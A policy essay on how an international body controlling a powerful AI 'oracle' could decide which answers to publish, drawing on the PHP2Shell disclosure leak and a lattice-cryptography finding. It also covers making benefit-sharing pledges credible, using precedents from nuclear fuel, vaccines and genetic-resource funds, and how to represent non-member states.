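Suppose two states share an oracle, and one asks for a cheaper way to make fertiliser. If only the asker gets the answer, its factories undercut its rival's. The asker gains 10 and the rival loses 8, so together they gain 2. If the body publishes the answer, each state gains 6, for a total of 12. The asker still prefers secrecy, because it gains 10 instead of 6 and doesn't bear the rival's loss.

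Publication looks better to both states if they take turns asking. Over two questions, one from each, a state gets 10 − 8 = 2 under secrecy and 6 + 6 = 12 under publication. Both should therefore want a publication rule when they sign the charter. Each will later be tempted, though, to make an exception for its own question.

A state that asks far more questions than its rival has less reason to agree. If it asks *h* questions for each one the rival asks, it does better under secrecy when

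10h − 8 > 6h + 6, or h > 3.5.

In the nine-member example body, the host gets 456 slots under the original rules and the other members get 344 between them, a ratio of only 1.3. If every answer had the same effects as the fertiliser answer, even the host would gain from publication. But a host with a comparable system of its own could gain even more by voting for compulsory publication and asking its own system the questions it wanted to keep secret.

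Compulsory publication would also discourage some useful questions. Asking takes staff time and a slot that could have gone to something else. If these are worth 7 to the asker, it makes a net gain of 3 from the fertiliser question under secrecy but a net loss of 1 under publication. It therefore won't ask if the answer must be published, even though the two states together would have gained 5. The body could fix this by giving the asker a partial refund when it publishes the answer. A refund worth 2 would be enough here.

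A refund won't help if publication would harm the asker. A finance ministry won't ask about a bank panic if depositors will read the answer, and a power company won't ask how someone could shut down its grid. These are some of the most valuable questions a state could ask, so the charter needs a way to keep them private. Publication would also stop members from asking for bargaining strategies to use against each other, but that would be a much smaller loss, because most of the asker's gain would have come at another member's expense.

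### True answers that do harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of his categories of hazard affect what the body controlling an oracle would have to hide.

With a data hazard, the details are dangerous, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, so the body could publish a summary that leaves them out. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to help an attacker, so publishing even a summary would be dangerous. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something that is already public but that few have noticed. Even announcing that the body had withheld an answer about a particular chemical could do this.

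Publishing questions and holding back answers therefore protects only against data hazards. Publishing the answer without the exact question or the asker's name is often better. The body could report once a year how many answers it withheld in each broad category, such as "biology".

### Publishing an attack on encryption

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Lattice cryptography, a leading replacement, relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, including a new quantum attack that an unreleased Claude model had found. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company saw no real-world risk to current security.

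Readers also had an independent assessment of Anthropic's results. Two weeks earlier, the company had given them to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is far from breaking the current US standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break their weakest versions. The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

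Showing an answer to independent experts for two weeks and then to everyone is a sensible model if the danger is distant and defenders need years to prepare. CIRG also asked AI companies to say which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. An oracle body should publish failed attempts to break a system too, because they show which systems are safer to adopt.

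However, CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, and an answer that looks harmless in November could be one step away from a dangerous one. Experts may struggle to judge how far a superintelligent system's answer is from practical use. CIRG's members used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost. An oracle body's reviewers would probably need similar help, preferably from an AI other than the oracle.

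Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a quick move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. If an oracle found a practical way to break the encryption now in use, the body that controlled the oracle could issue a similar warning and keep the method secret.

A warning without details could work in that case because organisations already know what to switch to. But outsiders couldn't check the warning, and rival researchers would learn from it that there was something to find. A host could also use the warning as an excuse to keep an answer to itself. Experts from several other members should therefore see the evidence before the body withholds anything.

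### How the PHP secret got out

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers prepared to fix two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server.

A developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but every possible repair had drawbacks, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't choose one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the resulting delay "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources. The team is now changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

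On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif showed that attackers could exploit the problem. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The repair came out ten weeks later, on 21 October.

During those weeks, the developers had to tell many other organisations about the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which needed time to package the fix. Large cloud companies also got advance notice, as did firewall providers, which could block attacks on sites that were slow to update. Eventually, nearly 100 companies were under the embargo, an agreement to keep the flaws secret until a set time.

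The flaws stayed secret until the last few days. On 20 October someone posted their catalogue numbers, supposed severity and affected versions on a public forum. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the poster had heard about the flaws from a contact and didn't know about the embargo. Calif also published a video of a working attack by mistake, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). The developers brought the release forward by a day, but couldn't publish at once because distributors were still packaging the fix.

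Then Chainguard, one of the distributors, released its repaired version more than six hours early. Attackers could now study the repair to work out the flaw while most users were still waiting for it. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other companies had confirmed attacks and that the rules then allowed early release. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that there had only been attempted attacks and that nobody had confirmed a successful one.

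More important for an oracle body, Lorenc says that one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same flaw using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. If this is accurate, a vague tip was enough for a competent team to find the flaw within hours.

Attackers started before the repair was ready, though it isn't clear how much the leak helped them. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the forum post. The security firm OffSeq reports in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) that its decoy servers received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the repair.

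The early damage was smaller than many had feared. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to break into. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and breach a network linked to the US government.

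The response was also disruptive, because governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The mild outcome isn't strong evidence that leaks are harmless, since the flaws proved hard to exploit and many sites had closed or updated.

For an oracle body, the case suggests that people who can repair a flaw should hear about it first, whether or not their government is a member. The body would need to tell each of them explicitly that the information is secret and until when. It should also plan for a leak by starting to prepare a repair as soon as it receives the answer. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that PHP's developers had reserved the right to publish early if details became public or attacks began. But they could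 use that right only once they had a repair to publish.

The length of the delay should depend on how soon someone else could find the same thing. If an attacker has a 5% chance each week of discovering a flaw independently, the chance over ten weeks is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If only a superintelligent system could find it, the flaw might stay secret much longer, until a rival had such a system.

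### Does publication make people less candid?

CERN's duty to publish its results helps other scientists find mistakes. In 2011 physicists in Italy announced that neutrinos sent from CERN appeared to travel faster than light, and asked others to check. The team later traced the result mainly to a loose fibre-optic cable, and other experiments found no such effect. If an oracle gave a wrong answer to one ministry in secret, the ministry might act on it before anyone noticed. But even CERN's main experiments wait about five years after collecting detailed data before they begin releasing it, so that their own teams can study it first.

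The IAEA needs more secrecy because it holds information that could help a country's enemies or commercial rivals. Its standard inspection agreement forbids it to share this information with other states, apart from specific details that its board needs. It can publish summaries if the board and the states concerned agree. It also publishes its overall conclusions each year about whether states have kept their nuclear material in peaceful use. An oracle body could similarly tell the public how it had applied its rules without publishing members' private files.

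The IMF's yearly reports on its members' economies are a better test of candour. Most governments now let the IMF publish them, and can ask it to delete passages that might cause panic in financial markets. Publication seems to lower countries' borrowing costs. Rachel Glennerster and Yongseok Shin found in *Does Transparency Pay?* (2008) that the extra interest countries paid on their debt fell by 11% on average when they became more transparent, for instance by publishing these reports.

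It is harder to tell whether publication made the reports less frank, because nobody knows what IMF staff would have written if the reports had stayed secret. In 2013 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that some officials were reluctant to discuss sensitive matters with staff, partly because they feared disclosure. This is evidence that governments held back information, but it doesn't show whether staff softened their conclusions.

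The US Federal Reserve provides stronger evidence. In 1993 it agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years, including those of past meetings, which most participants hadn't known existed. In 2008, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared meetings before and after the change and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement. In 2018, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat analysed the language of the transcripts and found that newer members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and that the benefit from better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

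Publication would embarrass the officials who write the questions, but not the oracle, just as it might embarrass a central banker. A health ministry that expected criticism might ask how to improve its hospitals in general, even if it needed to know why patients at one hospital were dying. The Federal Reserve study suggests that a five-year delay in publication doesn't remove this problem. Leaving out the asker's name would help, though readers could often guess it.

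### Why "members only" may not last

A charter that shares each answer with every member and nobody else depends on every government keeping the answers secret. News agencies often obtain the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran the day member states receive them.

Suppose each government has a 2% chance per year of leaking a particular answer. With nine governments, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 17%. With thirty, it is 45% within one year and 95% within five (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Over 30 days, the risk with thirty governments is only about 5%, so sharing answers only among members works much better as a short stage before publication than as a permanent rule. The true risk could be higher in the first days, when an answer is most newsworthy.

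Fear of a leak can also cause one, because a member that thinks the secret is about to get out has a reason to act before the others by patenting a drug, selling a currency or repairing its own computers. Others may notice and do the same. Chainguard released its repair early partly because so much was already public, and members of an oracle body would face similar pressure with more at stake.

The body could give each member a slightly different copy of an answer to trace leaks. This would deter careless officials but not a government that rewrote the answer before passing it to an ally. Letting officials read answers only in a secure room would reduce copying, but they could still remember the main idea. The only reliable way to protect the most dangerous answers is to let very few people read them.

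### A default with named exceptions

The best default is probably to give every member the answer at the same time and publish it 30 days later without the asker's name. The delay would give members' experts time to notice dangers the body's reviewers had missed. Non-members would be at a disadvantage for a month, which matters for a patent but much less for a wheat disease that takes years to control.

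The charter should list the exceptions, because a general exception for "security" could cover almost anything the host wanted to keep:

- *Unrepaired flaws.* The answer goes first to people who can repair the flaw. An asker that can't repair it learns which products are affected but not how to attack them. The body publishes the details once the repair is available, or after 90 days unless the board votes for longer. If the details leak, it warns the public immediately.
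- *The asker's own weaknesses.* Only the asker sees the answer, for up to five years. This doesn't apply if the answer also reveals another member's weaknesses.
- *Means of mass killing.* Nobody outside the review panel sees the answer, including the asker. The panel seals it, and only a unanimous vote of the members can release it.

A panel of five specialists could decide whether an answer fits the exception the board expected when it admitted the question. The body should employ the specialists directly, draw them by lot from a larger group, and exclude citizens of the asking state. For answers in technical fields, the panel could consult outside experts for two weeks, as Anthropic did with CIRG. Any three of the board's nine members could delay publication for another 14 days, but a longer delay would need six. PHP's two-year delay is a good reason not to require consensus for these decisions.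 Secrecy should end automatically unless six members vote to renew it, except for answers about the means of mass killing.

None of this would work if the host's engineers could read the answers first. The machine should encrypt its answers as it produces them, so that only the panel can open them, ideally in another country. The engineers might still find a way to read them inside the machine, so the body would need its own staff to inspect the equipment.

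The body should also publish how many exceptions each member received. If the host asked half of the questions but got 80% of the private answers, the other members would have grounds to investigate. They might find an innocent explanation, for example that the host was unusually worried about its power grid. An auditor from outside the host country could check this by reading the sealed files.

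## Making a benefit-sharing pledge credible

Even if an oracle body publishes an answer, most of the profit may go to countries whose firms can turn it into a product. Its charter might therefore include a benefit-sharing pledge, a promise to pass part of the gains to members or non-members that did not produce them.

A promise to share the gains from an oracle is cheap to make before those gains exist. Suppose a host promises to share a tenth of its gains and sees a 1% chance that they will reach $10 trillion. The promise has an expected cost of $10 billion when the host signs it. If the gains arrive, keeping the promise costs $1 trillion, and by then the host has both the money and the machines. Governments and companies have made similar promises about nuclear fuel, vaccines and genetic material, with very different results.

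### A share in a uranium plant and a store of fuel

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. The pledge was part of the bargain offered to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. But the article sets no quantities or dates and gives no one the power to enforce it, so a supplier can refuse almost any particular request without clearly breaking it.

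Iran tried to get something firmer in 1974, when the Shah's government lent France $1 billion and took a stake in Eurodif, a French-led company that enriched uranium for power stations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect share was 10%. The Washington Institute says Iran never received its 10% of the uranium.

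It isn't clear that France simply broke its word. According to the Arms Control Association, Ayatollah Khomeini at first had little interest in nuclear power after the 1979 revolution, and Iran cancelled enrichment work that the Shah had ordered. French companies wanted compensation, and *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021), a law report of a 1989 judgment, concerns their attempt to seize loan repayments due to Iran. Iranian officials say that France withheld the uranium under American pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* reports that Iran held up a settlement in July 1991 by asking for enriched uranium at the last moment.

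The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran got back $1.6 billion in total. American prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so this bought only about 60% as much as the original loan. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but still got no fuel. The plant was in France, and a shareholder can't make a government allow exports. A country that owned shares in an oracle would have the same problem if the host government blocked its access.

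The IAEA keeps a fuel bank in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supply of reactor fuel for political reasons. If such a country has complied with its inspection agreement, the head of the IAEA can sell it fuel from the bank at the market price, without its usual supplier's consent. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million towards the reserve if governments contributed another $100 million, which they did. The IAEA bought 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and the last of it arrived in December 2019.

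No country is known to have used the bank, so nobody has tested whether the fuel would arrive. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so a shipment would probably have to cross Russia or China. Still, the supplier most likely to refuse a sale does not control the uranium.

### What COVAX promised and delivered

COVAX was an international programme set up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them among countries. Gavi, which helped to run it, describes the original plan as about 950 million free doses for poorer countries by the end of 2021. Richer countries could buy up to another 950 million, and up to 100 million would go to people such as refugees. COVAX delivered far fewer doses on time:

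- In its first two rounds, it allocated about 238 million doses for delivery by May 2021. Countries received little more than 32 million, or about 13%, according to *More Pain, More Gain!*
- After six months of deliveries, it had binding commitments from manufacturers for up to 4.5 billion doses but had delivered 240 million, as Gavi reported.
- By 14 December 2021 it had shipped 694 million, of which 84% went to low- and middle-income countries (Gavi's *Situation Report #13* (2021)).
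- By the end of 2021 the total was 957 million, less than half of the target.
- By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had supplied nearly 2 billion doses, Respiratory Therapy reports. Its total was therefore close to the original figure, but two years late.

The poorest countries waited longest for COVID-19 vaccines. By December 2021, people around the world had received 9.72 billion doses from all sources, while low-income countries had received 73 million, less than 1% of the total. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* reports these figures and notes that COVAX's contracts reserved about a fifth of its own 2021 doses for high-income countries. In January 2022, low-income countries still had one of the widest gaps between the doses COVAX had allocated to them and those that had arrived, according to *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*.

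COVAX also did a lot of good. Respiratory Therapy cites an estimate that it helped prevent at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. By the end of 2021, more than half of the countries entitled to free doses had given at least one dose to 20% of their people, a key target for that year according to *Dr Seth Berkley's reflections on 2021 and the global imperative for 2022*.

COVAX had money and contracts, but it didn't control the vaccines. Richer governments had signed their own deals with manufacturers, which supplied them first. India then barred COVAX's main supplier, the Serum Institute of India, from exporting, and Health Policy Watch reports that COVAX had to cut its 2021 target to 930 million doses. The Indian government was facing a terrible wave of infections at home, and an oracle's host might have equally sympathetic reasons for keeping the benefits to itself during an emergency,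 when other countries would need them most.

### Contracts signed before the next pandemic

WHO has an older system for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. This led to the 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which gives manufacturers access to WHO's network of flu laboratories. In return, vaccine makers sign contracts that typically promise WHO about 10% of their production in a flu pandemic, some donated and the rest at affordable prices. There has been no flu pandemic since, so the contracts remain untested. Companies that use the network also owe a combined $28 million a year, and WHO has collected most of it. The companies need new virus samples every year, which gives them a reason to keep paying.

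The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend this idea to other diseases. Under its Article 12, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts giving WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production in a pandemic. WHO would get at least 10% of production free and the rest of its share at affordable prices. It would receive its share as the factories made it, so it would not have to wait for richer buyers. A fifth of the 9.72 billion COVID-19 doses given by December 2021 would have been about 1.9 billion, twice what COVAX delivered that year.

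But the agreement can't take effect yet. It opens for signature only after members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. In May 2026 WHO's members gave negotiators another year to finish the annex. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported on 16 November that the ninth round of talks had made progress but ended without agreement. More rounds will follow from January to March 2027, and members have recommitted to finishing by May, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

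The main dispute is over when a company must commit to sharing benefits. More than 80 states proposed standard contracts in December 2025 (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African governments want samples and genetic data to stay with the countries that supply them until a manufacturer has signed a contract. Algeria, speaking for them in November, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

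The European Union's own model includes binding contracts, but the EU opposes imposing full obligations on every researcher from the start, fearing that this would slow research and lead companies to avoid the system. An EU negotiator has criticised the developing countries' demands as a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied in September that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

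Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that governments should demand the benefits when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell its vaccine, rather than when a country shares a pathogen sample. Every manufacturer needs that permission, whereas a country that withholds a sample may have little leverage because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. It can also be technically impractical to prove which sample led to a product. Love's approach would work best in large, rich markets, so poorer countries would still depend on rich governments to enforce the bargain.

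### Seeds, genes and a nearly empty fund

Companies also profit from plants, animals and microbes that they find in other countries. Under the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, a user of a genetic resource must get consent from the country that provides it and agree with that country on how to share the benefits. Each deal is separate and many are confidential, so nobody has a reliable total of what countries have received.

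The Plant Treaty of 2001 replaced separate deals with one standard contract for many important crops. A company that uses material from the shared collection to develop a new variety, and then restricts others from breeding with it, owes 0.77% of sales of that variety. Breeding takes many years, and no company made a payment based on sales until 2018, when one paid about $119,000. The treaty's fund aimed to raise $116 million between 2009 and 2014 but raised less than a third of that, nearly all from governments.

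Genetic sequences in public databases left a further gap, because companies can use them without handling a plant or asking permission. The Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025, asks companies that profit from this data to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover. Its designers said it might raise $1 billion a year. By October 2026 it had received $7,085 from three small firms, and two more had pledged $3,571 (The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026)).

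The fund has a precise formula but no way to make anyone pay. A company that contributed would have higher costs than its competitors, and no country had a law encouraging contributions. Some companies also want assurances about how the fund will spend the money. Drug companies object to the fund's basic premise. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) found that the industry's main international association had lobbied for a "radical rethink" of it.

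At the UN biodiversity summit that month, negotiators considered the Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. The draft includes a detailed temporary formula for dividing the fund's money among countries, but would allow early payments only once the fund held $150 million. At the rate the fund took in money during its first 20 months, reaching that amount would take about 35,000 years.

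### Which features go with delivery

The table compares all these promises.

| Promise | Trigger | Enforcer | Amount promised | Amount delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IV | Peaceful use of nuclear energy | None named | No fixed amount | Impossible to measure |
| Iran's stake in Eurodif | Production at the plant | Courts, but France controlled exports | 10% of the uranium | No fuel; $1.6 billion back by the end of 1991 |
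| IAEA fuel bank | Loss of supply for political reasons | Head of the IAEA | 90 tonnes of uranium | Fully stocked in 2019; no known withdrawals |
| COVAX | Successful vaccines | Contracts, but no power over governments | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | 957 million on time; nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 |
| Influenza framework, cash | Each year of using the laboratory network | WHO | $28 million a year | Most of it |
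| Influenza framework, vaccines | A flu pandemic | Contracts with WHO | About 10% of production | Not yet due |
| Pandemic Agreement | A pandemic emergency | Contracts with WHO | Target of 20% of production, at least 10% free | Not in force |
| Nagoya Protocol | Use of a country's genetic resources | National courts and regulators | Varies by contract | No reliable total |
| Plant Treaty | Sale of a restricted crop variety | Standard contract | Fund target of $116 million for 2009–2014 | Less than a third, nearly all from governments |
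| Cali Fund | Profit from genetic sequence data | None | Possibly $1 billion a year | $7,085 in 20 months |

Six of these promises have come due and have measurable results: Eurodif, the fuel bank, COVAX, the influenza payments, the Plant Treaty and the Cali Fund.

Binding contracts weren't enough to guarantee benefits for Iran, COVAX or the Plant Treaty. An automatic formula makes it easier to see who has failed to pay, but the Plant Treaty and the Cali Fund both had formulas and received very little from companies. An independent holder is useful only if contributions arrive, and the Cali Fund, which the UN holds, has almost no money.

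The fuel bank and the influenza payments did best. In both cases, an independent organisation received the uranium or money before the emergency it was meant for. Iran and COVAX also paid in advance, but to the suppliers, which then held both the money and the goods. The holder of the deposit therefore matters as well as the timing.

Six cases are too few to prove much. Even if advance deposits made no difference, the two cases with deposits would also be the two successes one time in 15, or about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because this explanation came after the results were known. The successes were also small. The fuel bank cost about $150 million, and the influenza payments are minor expenses for large drug companies, so neither case shows that a state would hand over a trillion dollars. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a promisor can't withhold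 something it no longer controls.

### What AI companies have pledged

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The company would owe nothing until its profits reached a set share of the world's economic output, and the rate would then rise in steps. Under one illustrative schedule, it would owe 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. If world output were $100 trillion and the company made $2 trillion in profit, it would owe 1% of $900 billion plus 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion.

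The clause costs an ordinary company nothing, so companies could sign it early, and a contract could make it enforceable. Like the Plant Treaty, though, it has an automatic formula and a binding contract but no advance deposit. A company that signed could also move its profits to an affiliate that had not, or persuade its government to change the law. No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause.

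OpenAI's history shows how a pledge can change as the gains come closer. Its 2018 charter says that its primary duty is to humanity, but doesn't specify how much to share. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and capped investors' returns, with any excess going to the OpenAI nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

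Suppose the caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in total. If the company produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps. With a fixed 26%, it gets $2.6 trillion, leaving aside the extra shares and any dilution. If the company produced only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but gets $260 billion with the fixed share. The change helps the nonprofit if the total is below about $1.35 trillion and hurts it if the total is higher, which is the case the caps were designed for.

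OpenAI had good reasons to change, since it needed a lot of money and investors disliked the caps. The foundation also already has its shares, which makes them more like a deposit than a claim on future profits. But the public, whom the pledge was meant to benefit, had no contract to enforce. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated on the public's behalf and had no duty to protect people in other countries.

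Forethought's 2026 draft for an international AGI project goes further by giving foreign countries equity. Countries in good standing would receive 10% for free, with half of it divided equally among them and half by population. Suppose that 150 countries with 7 billion people qualify and the project distributes $1 trillion in a year. A country of 70 million people would get 0.033% of the total from the equal half and 0.05% from the other, or about $830 million, which is $12 per person. A country of 700,000 would get about $340 million, or nearly $500 per person.

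The draft's weakness is that it lets others withhold the promised payments. Distributing profits isn't on its list of major decisions, so the United States could use its 52% of the votes to reinvest all profits and pay nobody. Members would also decide which countries were in good standing, and could revoke a country's standing just before a large payment. The draft also promises non-members "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", but doesn't define "fair" or "resources". A stronger version would put the 10% in a trust outside the host country, require a minimum yearly payment, and let an independent court decide whether a country had broken the rules.

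### Depositing the benefits of an answer

A body can deposit some of what is needed to get and use the oracle's answers, though it can't deposit an answer before the oracle has produced it.

*Question slots.* The example body sets aside 100 of its 1,000 slots for non-members. The host could delay these slots until the end of the year and then declare an emergency. To prevent this, the body could program the machine to process one non-member question after every nine from members. The host would then have to wait for non-members' questions to be answered before getting more answers of its own. If non-members had no question ready, they could save the slot for later.

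Frequent sharing also reduces what the host can gain by cheating. If the body shared answers once a year, the host could take the benefit of up to 1,000 answers before anyone noticed. If it shared each answer as it arrived, the host would gain only one answer by breaking its promise. Frequent sharing offers little protection if that one answer is worth more than all the others.

*Computing capacity.* The body could give chips to an independent trustee for answering non-members' questions. Ho and colleagues mention the IAEA's fuel bank as a precedent for an organisation that shares access to AI. But uranium keeps for decades, while chips quickly fall behind newer ones. If their value compared with the newest chips halved every two years, a deposit would keep only a quarter of its relative value after four years, so the body would have to add to it each year. The trustee would also need a working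 copy of the system, because the chips would be useless without the model weights.

Depositing the previous version with the trustee once a new one was running would be safer than depositing the newest weights. The trustee would review questions under the same rules as the body. An older system might still be able to explain how to stop a wheat disease, and the host would lose less of its lead by sharing it. But a stolen superintelligent system would be dangerous even if it was a year old, so this would work only if the trustee's security was as good as the body's.

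An answer can reach everyone at no cost, but a vaccine made from it can still run short. A charter that shared only answers could therefore fail at the manufacturing stage, as COVAX did. Before receiving a medical answer, the asker could sign a licence allowing manufacturers in poorer countries to make the product. The licence would take effect automatically if the asker failed to supply an agreed share within, say, six months of starting production. Members' regulators could also make the licence a condition of selling the product, as Love suggests for vaccines. The oracle's log would make it easier to show where an invention came from, although a company could claim it had found the same molecule independently.

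Someone still has to pay for factories, clinics and trained staff in countries that lack them. Members could pay into a fund before each year's questions, and the machine could refuse questions from any member that hadn't paid. This copies the most useful feature of the influenza system, in which companies pay regularly for something they keep needing. If the host paid $10 billion and then broke its promise, the recipients would at least keep that money.

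A deposit of $10 billion wouldn't deter a host that stood to gain $1 trillion by breaking its pledge. It would only limit the other members' losses. Those members should therefore insist on the largest deposits at the start, while the host still needs their cooperation.

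## Representing non-members and poorer countries

A deposit can guarantee that a country outside the body gets some money, but it doesn't limit what members ask the oracle about that country. Suppose a copper exporter stays outside the example body and receives $100 million a year from the body's benefit fund. A member then asks the oracle for the lowest price the exporter's state mining company would accept, and uses the answer to pay the company $400 million a year less. The exporter is $300 million a year worse off than if the body had never existed, even though the body has paid everything it promised.

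A non-member may want a share of the gains, a voice in decisions, and protection from harm caused by other countries' questions. The payment gives the exporter only a share of the gains. Without a vote, it can't change the rules, and nobody has to tell it about the question. Even a vote might not protect it, because the other members could outvote it. The payment could also make the exporter less willing to complain if the member that asked the question helps decide who gets paid.

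### The case for giving outsiders a say

Many political philosophers hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. But almost every decision affects almost everyone a little, so this principle would give Peruvians a vote on Danish taxes. A more defensible version gives people a say when a decision could seriously harm them and they have no other way to protect themselves. A non-member would then have no claim to vote on the body's budget, but would have a strong claim to object to someone asking the AI about its power grid. This matters for most of humanity, since the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it only as feasible.

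Outsiders also know things that members don't. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN set up to assess the evidence on AI, warns that safeguards against misuse may not fit how people use AI in poorer countries. It gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Reviewers from nine rich countries might approve a question about mobile payments without realising how many Kenyans depend on them.

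Forethought's more self-interested argument is that non-members would have less reason to steal the weights or race to build a rival system if they were treated well. This is a good argument for concessions to China or India, but a poor one for Chad, which could do neither. A charter based only on security would therefore probably give the most to the states best able to do damage. The argument from serious harm supports concessions to Chad, because it has so few other defences.

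### The case against

New York University's Center on International Cooperation says in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that including every country gives a process legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything of substance. If 180 governments had to discuss a software flaw before anyone repaired it, attackers might find it first or learn of it from a leak.

Giving seats to poor countries could even strengthen the host, because it may be able to buy their support cheaply, as the small sums of extra US aid to Security Council members suggest. Under a two-thirds rule, the host of a nine-member body needs the votes of five other members. If six aid-dependent countries joined with full votes, a decision would need ten of 15 votes. A host that bought all six new votes would then need only three of the other eight original members, instead of five.

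The body can avoid this by counting non-members' votes separately and letting them block certain decisions but not help pass any. A host that bought their votes could then keep them from blocking a decision, but would still need its five partners to pass it. A secret ballot would also help, because the host couldn't check how non-members had voted.

### How other institutions represent weaker states

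The IAEA's 35-member Board combines expertise with geography, and every region has a seat, whatever its wealth. Under the rules printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), the outgoing Board chose the nine members (now ten) "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It also chose the most advanced member from any of the eight regions not represented among those nine. The full membership elected the rest, with regard to fair representation.

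The IAEA has found it very hard to change the seats on its Board of Governors. In 1999 its members approved an amendment that would add seats for regional groups, but 120 states must accept it before it takes effect. The IAEA (2025) reported that 68 had done so by June 2025, only four of them in the previous two years. At that rate it would reach 120 in about 2051. Division into blocs is part of the reason. In a working group in the 1990s, seven delegations backed one plan, four backed another and five backed a third, according to an IAEA report. VCDNP's *A Negotiating History of the Composition of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026) also covers the dispute over "arealess" states, which belong to no regional group. An oracle body should set its regional seats by a formula that updates automatically.

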